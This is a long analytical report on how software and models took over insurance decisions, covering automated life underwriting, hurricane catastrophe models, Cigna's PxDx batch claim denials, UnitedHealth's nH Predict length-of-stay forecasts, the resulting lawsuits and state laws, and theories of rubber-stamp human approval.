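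*Automated Life Underwriting* (Batty and Kroll, 2009) surveyed 87 insurers and found that 29% used automated underwriting. On average, the systems decided 41% of their cases alone, recommended a decision in 15%, and produced no answer in 44%, but some insurers let the system decide every case and others let it decide none. Nearly all the systems applied the insurer's own underwriting guidelines as computer rules, and only one insurer reported using a predictive model. The software therefore mostly strengthened the control already held by the people who compiled the underwriting manual.

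Interviews with 14 of these insurers explain much of the spread. *Automated Life Underwriting* (Batty, Moore and McCarty, 2010) found that systems typically decided about 80% of applications for small policies without medical tests, which were often capped at $100,000 or $250,000. Insurers that tried to automate full medical underwriting struggled to automate more than a third of decisions, because the software couldn't read the free text in doctors' reports and a full underwriting manual took thousands of rules to encode.

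Sales agents were used to calling underwriters to argue for a client, and some insurers used the change to limit the number of exceptions that underwriters could grant. One company expected so few lenient decisions under the new system that it cut the death rate assumed in its prices by 5%, and its early claims were consistent with that. This limited evidence suggests that underwriters had used some of their freedom to give discounts that the risk didn't justify.

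Automation also caused problems. Three insurers said that junior underwriters no longer got the easy cases they used to learn on, much as Beunza and Millo feared for traders on the exchange floor. Another insurer found appeals harder to review because there was no underwriter to ask about the original decision.

### Faster decisions with less evidence

The main change since then has been in the evidence insurers collect. In accelerated underwriting, an insurer waives the medical examination and the blood and urine tests for applicants who look like good risks, and relies instead on the application form, prescription records, driving records and other data. The first American programmes date from 2012, according to *A Decade into Accelerated Underwriting* (Seeman and Goehrke, 2023), which reports a survey of 31 insurers by Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). People still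 took part in a large majority of accelerated decisions.

An underwriter can have the same formal authority as her predecessor but approve an applicant without the cholesterol reading her predecessor would have had. If a rule or model was used to waive the test, it has influenced her decision even if she reads every page in the file.

The most detailed recent figures come from Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025), which covers 30 American insurers. Of the applications they processed in 2024, about 12% were eligible for a fully automated decision, 47% were eligible for an accelerated decision involving a person, and 41% went through traditional underwriting. The survey doesn't report what share of policies were issued without an underwriter. That share could be somewhat above 12%, because 86% of approved applicants in the automated group ended up with a policy, compared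 with 63% in the traditional group. It could also be lower if the software passed many eligible cases to a person.

In 2001, 14% of applications did not go to an underwriter, so the proportion has apparently hardly changed in more than 20 years. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because Gen Re left out simple policies with a few health questions and an automatic answer. Automation has gone much further in group cover. Insurance Business' *Automation surges in US group medical underwriting* reports that automated systems processed an average of 69% of the applications that required evidence of health.

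Newer forms of AI haven't yet produced a clear shift. *AI adoption accelerates in life insurance underwriting* (Lisay) reports a 2026 survey by the insurer Pacific Life, in which about 20% of executives said AI was fully integrated into their daily work and another 24% used it regularly to support decisions. *AI and Life Underwriting in Transition* (Poon Affat, 2026) reports an expert panel's view that AI is already useful but that its value varies widely between insurers.

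### How holdouts measure what the model misses

An insurer that stops testing blood can't tell from its files which applicants the tests would have caught. It could wait for death claims, but those take years. Many insurers therefore choose a random sample of the applicants who qualify for the faster route (a random holdout) and put them through full underwriting anyway.

Suppose a model clears 10,000 applicants as standard risks and the insurer fully tests a random 500 of them. The underwriters agree about 460, whom they rate at 100. They rate 30 others at 150 and would refuse the remaining ten, whose mortality they put at 400. The average for the sample is 109, so the insurer should expect about 9% more deaths than if it had tested everyone. Insurers call this excess mortality slippage. The insurer can also estimate from the sample that about 190 of the 9,500 untested applicants should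 have been refused, but it can't tell which ones.

In Gen Re's survey, 59% of insurers used holdouts, and those that could estimate the share sent an average of 9% of applications through them. Two thirds of the insurers estimated their slippage at between 6% and 15%, and almost a quarter estimated that it was higher. Most add a charge for it to their prices, but 21% do not. An actuary who sets this charge changes the price for every customer in the programme, including the healthy ones, whereas an underwriter changes it for one applicant at a time.

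Holdouts can also miss applicants with something to hide, who may withdraw when the insurer asks for blood. If they do, the remaining sample will look healthier than the people who got through untested. Holdouts also show what full underwriting would have predicted, rather than how long people live. Even so, they give life insurers a direct estimate of what they lose by skipping full underwriting, which mortgage lenders lacked for the applicants they refused.

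### From a simulated storm to the price of a policy

Life insurers have millions of deaths to learn from, but a home insurer in Florida has only a few large hurricanes. In 1992 Hurricane Andrew bankrupted 11 insurers there that had badly underestimated their possible losses. A young firm called Applied Insurance Research (AIR) had come much closer with a computer simulation, and the industry soon adopted such catastrophe models. They work as follows:

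1. The modellers take the records of past hurricanes, including their paths, sizes and air pressures, and recombine these features at random into tens of thousands of plausible storms. Each has an assumed chance of occurring in a given year.
2. For every storm, the program calculates the wind at each insured building.
3. The insurer supplies the building's location, value and type of construction. Damage curves, drawn from engineering and old claims, convert the wind into a loss.
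4. The program applies the terms of the insurance and adds up the losses, storm by storm.

For an invented house worth $400,000, with the storms reduced to three kinds and no deductible, the result might be:

| Storm at the house | Chance per year | Damage | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4% | $20,000 | $800 |
| Strong | 1% | $80,000 | $800 |
| Severe | 0.2% | $240,000 | $480 |
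| Total | | | $2,080 |

The insurer adds its expenses, its profit, and the cost of being able to pay in a terrible year. That last cost can be large because a hurricane hits many houses at once. An insurer covering 10,000 such houses on one stretch of coast expects claims of $20.8 million in an average year but has a 1.2% chance of losing at least $800 million. It must hold capital or buy reinsurance to cover such a loss, and it usually uses the model to work out how much.

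An underwriter can usefully check the facts about the buildings. *Insurers’ computer models deeply flawed* (St. John, 2010) reports that after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, insurers were found to have entered floating casinos in Mississippi as concrete buildings on land. But nobody sees enough severe hurricanes in a career to judge whether their yearly chance is 0.2% or 0.3%.

### Four scientists in Bermuda

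The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 cost insurers more than $80 billion, according to an article in a Society of Actuaries (2009) publication. The models had missed much of the damage. In slides for actuaries, the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter summed up the industry's response as "Throw out the models", but noted that regulators and rating agencies wanted more detail from them.

Risk Management Solutions (RMS), the modelling firm whose software many reinsurers used, decided to replace the long-term average frequency of hurricanes with a forecast for the next five years. It had little data for such a forecast, so it asked experts. *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010) describes how RMS brought four scientists together in a Bermuda hotel on a Saturday in October 2005 and asked them how many hurricanes would form, and how many would reach land, between 2006 and 2010.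 They gave four different estimates, all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. The expected number of major hurricanes hitting the United States rose from 0.63 to 0.90 a year, an increase of 43%.

If all three chances in the table rise by that much, the expected loss on the invented house goes from $2,080 to about $2,970, although the house itself has not changed. RMS gave a similar figure in April 2006, when it said the higher frequencies would increase modelled annual losses by an average of 40% across the Gulf Coast, Florida and the Southeast, according to Insurance Journal (2006).

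When the model was released, Insurance Journal (2006) reported that the panel's purpose was to "confirm this new view of risk". But Jim Elsner, one of the four scientists, told St. John, "We were just winging it." By 2010 he and another member no longer supported the estimates, while a third, Tom Knutson, said he would give the same assessment again.

The new number affected the market before RMS released the finished model in May 2006. In December 2005 A.M. Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, announced that it would test whether insurers could survive two 100-year hurricanes in a row, as calculated by the five-year model. According to St. John, this meant the industry needed another $82 billion. By January 2006 at least six reinsurers were pricing contracts on the new basis.

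Florida's insurers passed the cost on to their customers. State Farm added $1.5 billion to its estimate of potential hurricane losses and bought more reinsurance from its parent company, which led to a 47% rate increase in Florida. St. John acknowledges that prices would have gone up after Katrina anyway, so the new hurricane frequency explains only part of the increases.

Florida was the only state where a commission of experts reviewed catastrophe models before insurers could use them to set rates. Its reviewers objected to how RMS had picked the four scientists and to how few it had invited. RMS withdrew the model in 2007 when it learned that they planned to reject it. But the commission had no power over foreign reinsurers, whose charges were part of what Florida's homeowners paid. Allstate got around the commission more directly by raising its long-term model's loss estimates by 41%,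 which it mentioned only briefly in a 4,000-page request for higher rates.

### The cost of disagreeing

An underwriter in Florida who still expected 0.63 hurricanes a year could offer cheaper cover within the approved rates. But the companies his employer depended on still used the model. His employer would have had to buy reinsurance at a price based on 0.90 hurricanes a year and hold enough capital to pass A.M. Best's test, so it could have lost money on his policies even if he was right about the number of hurricanes.

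RMS's competitors faced the same pressure. Karen Clark, the founder of AIR, urged A.M. Best not to require a model based on untested theories. AIR then produced its own five-year model but warned clients that it considered only the long-term version credible.

The sceptics did better over the next five years. RMS's model implied at least 11 hurricane landfalls in the United States by the end of 2010, but there were only four, none of them major and none in Florida. RMS replied, reasonably, that one quiet spell doesn't disprove a forecast. If major hurricanes strike independently of each other, the chance of none in five years is about 4% at the old frequency and 1% at the new one. The outcome therefore favours the old frequency by roughly four to one, though it was unlikely under either.

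RMS's next revision shows that the market followed the model selectively. In October 2008 seven experts ranked 39 climate models by distributing tiddlywinks among them, and the forecast fell from 0.90 to 0.80 major hurricanes a year, reversing more than a third of the 2005 increase. Roger Pielke, one of the seven, later ranked the same models with a random number generator and got nearly the same answer. Many underwriters "set aside" the lower figure that year, according to a broker at Towers Watson, although the industry had quickly accepted the higher one.

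People therefore did override catastrophe models, often in ways that raised prices. St. John cites a 2008 survey by Bermuda's regulators, which found that four out of five reinsurers there adjusted their models and two thirds increased the property values that insurers had reported. Some of this was sensible, given how bad the data were. Home insurers could also choose among models. When State Farm applied for a rate increase in 2010, it switched to a model whose loss estimates were 18% higher than those of its previous model. Human adjustments in insurance mostly helped the companies that made them charge more, whereas those at the rating agencies had mostly enlarged the AAA tranches that issuers wanted.

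### Where judgement kept its weight

The Florida market had unusually detailed models and powerful outsiders who insisted on their use. Paula Jarzabkowski, Rebecca Bednarek and Paul Spee studied a much wider range of business in *Making a Market for Acts of God* (2015), based on years of watching reinsurance underwriters at work. They found that underwriters combined a model's output with what they knew about the client and the region, and relied more on judgement where data were poor or the risk was unusual. An underwriter asked to cover floods in a country with few records, for example, may have no reliable model output to use.

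A reinsurance underwriter seldom sets the price of a large contract alone, because several reinsurers usually share it. A broker collects quotes from some of them and then offers the whole group a single price, and each decides how much of the risk to take. An underwriter who thinks the price is too low can take a smaller share or none, so she has authority over her own company's exposure but only some influence over the price.

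European regulation has since tied underwriting more closely to models. Under the EU's Solvency II Directive, which has applied since 2016, an insurer may calculate its required capital with its own model if the supervisor approves. The insurer must first pass the "use test" by showing that it uses the model widely in running the company and that the model plays an important role in its decisions. The aim is to stop insurers from presenting a favourable model to the supervisor and ignoring it when they do business.

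The rule lets an underwriter depart from the model on some contracts, but a company whose underwriters regularly ignored the model would have trouble satisfying it. Managers therefore have a reason to discourage dissent or to turn it into a proposal to change the model. Such a proposal needs evidence, and a major change needs the supervisor's approval. The Directive also requires insurers to check the model's results against experience, so a well-documented objection has a better chance as a proposal than it would have had at an underwriter's desk. An underwriter who merely distrusts a client's management will find it harder to turn her doubts into a proposal.

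### Algorithms at Lloyd's and the regulators' response

At Lloyd's of London, where groups of investors called syndicates share large risks, one form of automation gives some underwriters more influence. A lead underwriter negotiates the price and terms, and other syndicates each take a share on those terms. Ki, a syndicate that the insurer Brit developed with Google Cloud, began trading in 2021 and uses an algorithm to decide what share to take behind approved leaders. Ki can therefore back a leader's price without a second underwriter looking at the individual risk. Human followers could refuse a price they thought foolish. When Ki follows instead, the quality of the result depends more on the leader's judgement and on Ki's rules for whom to follow.

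American regulators have concentrated on how insurers manage their models. In August 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, adopted guidance for reviewing accelerated underwriting. The guidance covers data sources, predictive models and possible unfair discrimination, according to the NAIC's *Accelerated Underwriting*. Under the NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on AI, insurers should consider how far people are involved in the final decision when choosing their controls. The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for life and health insurance, but not for home insurance, which is not on its high-risk list. It classes AI that assesses or prices individual life and health customers as high-risk and requires that people be able to oversee it.

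## What did insurers' doctors decide when software picked the claims to deny?

Health insurers also decide which claims to pay, which is a separate job from underwriting because the patient already has a policy. Records from one American insurer, Cigna, show how long its doctors spent on each sign-off, a kind of evidence that underwriting rarely leaves.

A nurse at an American health insurer can approve a payment, but many states require a doctor to make the final decision to refuse one on medical grounds, usually that the treatment wasn't "medically necessary". A wrong approval costs the insurer some money, but a wrong denial can leave a patient with a large bill or without treatment. Regulators expect the insurer's doctor, known as a medical director, to read the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use her own expertise.

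### Denials in batches

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system that left out those steps. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna had recruited in 2010 to find savings, developed it with his team. Cigna called it PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It worked like this:

1. Muney's team listed certain tests and procedures, along with the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one.
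2. After a treatment, Cigna received a claim with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis, and software compared them with the list.
3. If the codes matched, Cigna paid automatically.
4. If they didn't match, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director.
5. The medical director signed the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.

"We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took ten seconds. Company documents show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending a slower average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February, and two others denied more than 80,000 and 63,000.

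PxDx was a list and made no statistical predictions. Whoever wrote the list decided which claims would fail, much as the compilers of a life insurer's manual decided how many points to count against an applicant for high blood pressure. The medical directors had formal authority over each denial but no patient records on which to base a different decision. ProPublica doesn't report how often, if ever, one of them took a claim out of a batch.

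The counts come from an internal spreadsheet with a column headed "PxDx", and former Cigna doctors said the figures in that column were denials. Several of these witnesses were anonymous, but Muney was named. He said PxDx denials were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". His account is the most convincing because he helped design the system and still defends it.

His defence was about cost. A nurse and a doctor reviewed each ordinary denial, which could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims unread. In 2014, for example, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test this way. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A proper review of each claim would have cost more than that, so the saving depended on doctors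 not reading the files.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The company said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right codes. Cigna (2023) said in a press release that the process covered a small number of relatively low-cost procedures.

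In Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a Cigna spokesperson said that PxDx leaves medical directors more time for complex cases. The spokesperson also said that PxDx can't prevent care, because the review happens after treatment, and that a denial costs patients nothing extra if they use in-network providers, meaning those with a Cigna contract. In court, Cigna (2024) called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that PxDx only checks whether a patient's plan covers a treatment. It also pointed out that other insurers have similar systems.

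Cigna is right that a review after treatment can't stop that treatment. Its claim about costs is harder to reconcile with its own 2014 presentation on the nerve test, which warned of "increased out of pocket costs". PxDx also couldn't have done much to speed up payment for a test that Cigna already paid for without review. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PxDx, made a similar point, saying that Cigna had been paying all these claims and then stopped.

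### Four minutes a case

Cigna's medical directors reviewed other cases one at a time. Many were prior authorisations, in which a patient needs the insurer's approval before an expensive treatment, so a denial could prevent the treatment. Debby Day, who did this work at Cigna from 2005 to 2022, described it in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). A nurse prepared each file and drafted the wording for any denial she recommended. Some doctors pasted in the nurse's text and moved on. Day and another former medical director said people at Cigna called this "click and close".

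Monthly spreadsheets from early 2022 listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorisation and four and a half for a hospital discharge. Cigna said these were the average times its doctors took, but Day and others understood them as maximums. The spreadsheets also listed a score for each doctor. The reporters could reproduce 87% of the scores by multiplying a doctor's cases by the minutes allotted to each and dividing by the time worked. A doctor who handled 120 prior authorisations in eight hours would score 100%. In 2020, Cigna told Day to score at least 70% or risk dismissal. That would mean 84 prior authorisations in an eight-hour day, at just under six minutes each.

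A doctor working to a time target can still open the file, unlike one using a batch system. Day did, and found that a nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of a patient's neck when the injury was to the hip. In another case, the file listed a newborn's mother as the patient. Day could correct these mistakes, though the time she took lowered her score. Under PxDx, being more careful would not have changed which denials a doctor signed.

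Cigna described Day as a "disgruntled former employee". It said it forbids doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation, that it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, and that it didn't tie doctors' pay to denials or handle times. It also argued that approving a request is quicker than denying it. Another former medical director said denying was quicker, because the nurse had already written the denial. Cigna also said the reporters' copy of the spreadsheet was inaccurate, but wouldn't say how.

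Day's account of the pressure is well supported, including by a 2019 email in which her boss listed transaction volume among the factors that determined raises and bonuses. The evidence doesn't show how many wrong denials resulted. Day said she and others had asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, and that nobody would tell them.

Even four minutes is 200 times as long as the PxDx average. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for two months. Cigna's spreadsheet listed just over 70 doctors. So Muney was right that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors.

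### A forecast of days in care

UnitedHealth's nH Predict, built by its subsidiary naviHealth, is more like the models used in lending and life insurance. It forecasts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database, according to Potter (2026), *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry. The dispute is about the tool's use in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's health insurance for older Americans.

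Internal documents reported by the news site STAT set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast. Staff who missed it risked discipline, Potter writes. For one patient with a 17-day forecast, 1% is about four hours, so the target makes more sense as an average. Across 100 such patients, it would allow 17 extra days in total, and one patient who needed twice the forecast would use them all.

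UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide for planning care, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Even if that is true, the forecast could still largely determine when coverage ended, provided staff had to follow it. Whether they had to in practice is a question for the lawsuit.

According to the insurance broker NFP, a US Senate committee found that claims software had contributed to a surge in denials of this kind of care. The decisions didn't necessarily get worse, though, because insurers may have been approving too much before.

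### What the courts have decided so far

Neither Cigna nor UnitedHealth has yet faced a trial over these systems, so no court has found that software made the decisions.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They said their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did decide, using the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He had to assume at that stage that the patients' factual allegations were true, and decide whether Cigna would then have broken the law. Drozd held that the plans' promise can't mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that the doctors allegedly couldn't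 even oversee the algorithm at 1.2 seconds a claim.

Drozd settled one factual question, finding that PxDx hadn't processed three of the six patients' claims. A Cigna medical officer had declared that every PxDx denial generates its own letter and that these three patients had never received one, and the patients offered no evidence against this. Drozd also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that covered their treatments. The surviving part of the lawsuit mainly challenged how Cigna made its decisions, so the patients could in principle win it even if a careful doctor would have refused the same claims.

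In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Two patients remain as plaintiffs. In their August *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed deadlines of 29 October 2026 for the patients' request to sue on behalf of a wider class and 11 January 2027 for Cigna's response. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

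The case against UnitedHealth began in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The judge ruled that federal law displaced several state-law claims but let the contract claims proceed, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The contract claims are based on plan documents stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions, according to *AI in insurance coverage decisions* by the lawyers Chipman and Graham (2026).

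In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over at least some of the documents the plaintiffs requested in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence a year after the deadline, as the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) shows. Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar suit over the same tool.

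### What state laws now require

Before 2025, California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary, but it set few requirements for what that person had to do. The state's Senate Bill 1120, passed in 2024 and in force since January 2025, requires the professional to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. It also bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity, and bars an insurer's tool from relying solely on data about groups of patients.

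Other states have passed similar laws. Texas bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to review each one individually and to use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Nebraska doesn't let insurers use AI as the only basis for a denial. These laws would stop doctors from signing batches of denials they hadn't read, but they don't set a minimum time for a review. A doctor with a demanding target could technically comply by opening each file briefly.

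State insurance laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, or to coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage. The federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers in February 2024 that they can't end a patient's care solely because of a predicted length of stay.

### The denials nobody appealed

The suit against UnitedHealth alleges that patients appealed only about 0.2% of the denials and won about 90% of those appeals. Some people have since quoted the 90% figure as an error rate. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers together issued 3.2 million denials in 2023, and patients appealed about 12% of them and won more than 80% of those appeals.

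| Out of every 10,000 denials | UnitedHealth, as alleged | All Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients appealed | 20 | about 1,200 |
| Insurer or reviewer reversed | 18 | more than 960 |
| Nobody appealed | 9,980 | about 8,800 |

The alleged UnitedHealth figures imply an error rate anywhere from about 0.2%, if every denial that nobody appealed was correct, to nearly 100%, if all of those denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% rate for appealed denials is likely too high for the rest. But many patients with good cases may be too ill to appeal or may not know that they can, and others owe too little to bother. Howrigon said insurers know when patients "will grumble but still write a check".

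A careful denial can still be reversed on appeal, because the patient's doctor may have sent in new records. An appeal can also fail when the denial was wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that showed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, lacked vitamin D, and it rejected his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer later found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

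A low appeal rate is poor evidence that patients accepted the decisions. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood without any doctor reading the file.

Insurers could measure the errors directly by adapting the holdouts that life insurers use. They would give independent doctors the full records for a random sample of denials that nobody appealed. If the doctors would have approved 100 claims in a sample of 500, the error rate among such denials would be about 20%, give or take four percentage points.

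## What turned approval into a formality, and why was the signature kept?

Approval became a formality for different reasons. A Cigna doctor who signed a batch of denials had no time to read the files, and more time for each case would have solved that problem. It would not have helped a Florida underwriter, who had no way to check how often major hurricanes strike, even after studying an application for a week. Nor would it have helped a naviHealth case manager, who might know her patient well enough to disagree with the forecast but risked her job if she did so too often.

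The table separates six ways control passed to a model and compares each with the conditions that Aghion and Tirole thought would give a subordinate more say: overload, urgency, performance measurement, several superiors, reputation and lenient rules.

| How control passed | Clearest case | A case without it | Nearest factor in the theory | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many cases to read | Cigna's batches of denials | S&P's committee on the first CPDO, which debated a single product | Overload, and urgency when minutes count | Software doesn't work harder because nobody checks it |
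| The model had information the approver lacked | Freddie Mac's mortgage software | Cigna's list, which used less information than the patient's file | None of the six, but the whole theory starts from unequal knowledge | An approver can question a subordinate, but not a secret formula |
| Disagreement had a price | Lenders approving a mortgage after a "caution" | S&P's upward adjustments to CDOs, which suited its clients | Lenient rules, under which stopping a project late is costly | Outsiders imposed the cost before the loan was even made |
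| Targets rewarded agreement | naviHealth's forecasts of days in care | German banks that let staff bypass the software | Performance measurement | The target measured agreement, not results |
| Outsiders used the same model | Hurricane models in Florida | Reinsurance in places with few records | Several superiors | The outsiders had no authority over the underwriter |
| People lost the skill to judge | Junior life underwriters who no longer get the easy cases | Experienced floor traders in the Flash Crash | None | The theory covers one decision, so nobody's skill can fade |

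Of these six, only better information gives an approver a good reason to defer. Freddie Mac could compare its worksheet with later foreclosures, and the worksheet identified bad loans that experienced reviewers had missed. Cigna did not have this justification, because its software compared two codes and a doctor who opened the file would have had more information. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims marked for denial did not even include the patient's race and gender. Florida's underwriters did not know the true hurricane frequency, but neither did the modellers, who had averaged four scientists' estimates.

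Cigna's doctors had so many denials to sign partly because of the decision to sign without reading the claims. Batch signing made it profitable to refuse small claims that Cigna had been paying because they cost too much to review. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, overload starts with too many subordinates, but at Cigna it started with the unread signature. Hiring more doctors might not have restored their control, because if each claim had needed a real review, Cigna would probably have gone back to paying most of them.

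### Targets and the price of disagreement

Targets can change who controls a decision even after a model is in use. In STAT articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, former naviHealth case managers say they had more freedom to depart from the algorithm before UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020. In 2022, managers set a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and they tightened it to 1% the next year. Case managers gathered the records, ran the algorithm and could ask for more days, but a company doctor made the final decision.

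Three former case managers told STAT that most of their requests for more time failed. The doctors deferred to the algorithm even when staff argued for an extension, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). One of the three, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for late paperwork and for missing its performance goals, including the one for length of stay. UnitedHealth replied that it judges staff on many measures. The internal documents are strong evidence that the target existed, but there is less evidence of what the doctors would have decided without it.

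Aghion and Tirole had in mind payment for good results, but NaviHealth's target rewarded staff for matching the forecast, whether or not it was right. The target could also make a bad forecast look accurate, because a patient whose coverage ends on day 17 may well leave that day. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that the length of past stays partly reflects who could afford to remain.

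People in these fields could overrule a model, but mainly in the direction that suited their employers or clients. Disagreeing in the other direction often carried a greater risk. A lender that approved a borrower after a "caution" took on more risk, but if it refused her, it lost only her business. S&P risked losing a bank's business only if it made the AAA tranche smaller, and most of the adjustments that Griffin and Tang measured made it larger. Many insurance underwriters accepted RMS's higher hurricane forecast but not the lower one that followed.

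### Pressure from outside and the loss of skill

An insurer can give its staff more time and drop its targets, but it can't choose the model that its reinsurers use. A.M. Best and the reinsurers made it expensive for a Florida insurer to act on an estimate lower than the model's, whatever its underwriters believed. This differs from Aghion and Tirole's theory, in which several superiors each check less because they share the benefit of checking.

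Outsiders can also weaken an approval process by learning how to pass it. Benmelech and Dlugosz write that many of the new structured products "were engineered to obtain high ratings". A rating committee could be free to refuse any deal and still see mostly deals that bankers had designed to pass.

The evidence on lost skill is thin in finance and better in aviation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Two of its three pilots had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, where pilots spend more time watching the systems than steering. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the computer handed control to the crew. One pilot raised the aircraft's nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. Elish notes that others have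 suggested lost skill as a main cause, but confusing alarms also contributed, as did controls that hid each pilot's actions from the other.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, predicts something similar for lawyers who review AI-drafted contracts instead of writing their own. It recommends regular practice without the system, as pilots have, but doesn't measure lawyers' decline. Aghion and Tirole remark that a superior may get better at checking with experience, but they don't consider one who stops checking and gets worse. This loss of skill takes years, so it usually follows one of the other changes and makes it harder to undo, because extra time is of little use to reviewers who no longer know what to look for.

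### Why the organisations kept the signature

An empty approval is easy to keep and can be risky to drop. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt the procedures that laws, professions and public opinion treat as proper, and that this brings them trust and resources whether or not the procedures help with the work. They wrote that using an accepted technique "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence".

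Where such a procedure fits the work badly, an organisation can keep it but let the work depart from the procedure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Everyone then assumes their colleagues are doing their jobs properly. Meyer and Rowan think this assumption of good faith may be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts. They don't regard the arrangement as fraud, and they take no position on whether it is harmful overall.

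An organisation could instead admit that the procedure does nothing, but it would then lose the trust the procedure brings. Alan Muney, who designed PxDx, essentially made this admission after leaving Cigna, but the company denied it.

Meyer and Rowan also expected empty procedures to be common in organisations whose results outsiders can't easily judge, and they expected these organisations to avoid collecting data on their own performance. The financial cases fit this loosely. Freddie Mac could count foreclosures, and it openly reduced the share of loans that needed human review. Debby Day, the former Cigna doctor, said nobody would tell her how often appeals overturned denials. But the law explains at least as much of the difference between the two companies, since many states required a doctor for medical denials regardless of what Cigna measured.

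Rules on automated decisions often apply only if no person takes part. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) suggests that companies may try to escape these rules by adding someone who approves whatever the system recommends. Wagner calls this "quasi-automation". He says its signs include a person having too little time, training or information, and more legal liability than their control would justify.

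One of Wagner's examples is the police officer who searches airline passengers picked out by an algorithm. The officer can in theory ignore a recommendation, but EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to assess a traveller, and the police also want the searches done so that they can test the algorithm. The officer is personally liable for a mistaken search, while Wagner found no framework for holding the software's developers liable. He shows that organisations can benefit from such an arrangement, but he mostly infers their motives. His view that officers follow every recommendation rests partly on conversations with people who know the system.

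Financial firms mostly kept people who already had the right to decide, so Wagner's account of firms adding people only partly fits. Cigna fits it best. A former executive who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that he and his colleagues "thought it might fall into a legal gray zone", and that the company's lawyers approved it. But Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who merely signed the software's output would find it hard to meet the state's requirement to be objective and flexible in each case. Medicare and Medicaid have a system that automatically stops payment of wrongly coded claims, but it doesn't refuse claims on medical grounds. The comparison suggests Cigna kept its doctors in the process because a medical refusal required one, not because it wanted their judgement on each claim.

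### Who takes the blame

A signature also provides someone to blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the press blamed human error. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but they had no direct gauge of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored a recurring fault. American aviation rules still make the pilot the "final authority" over an aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does.

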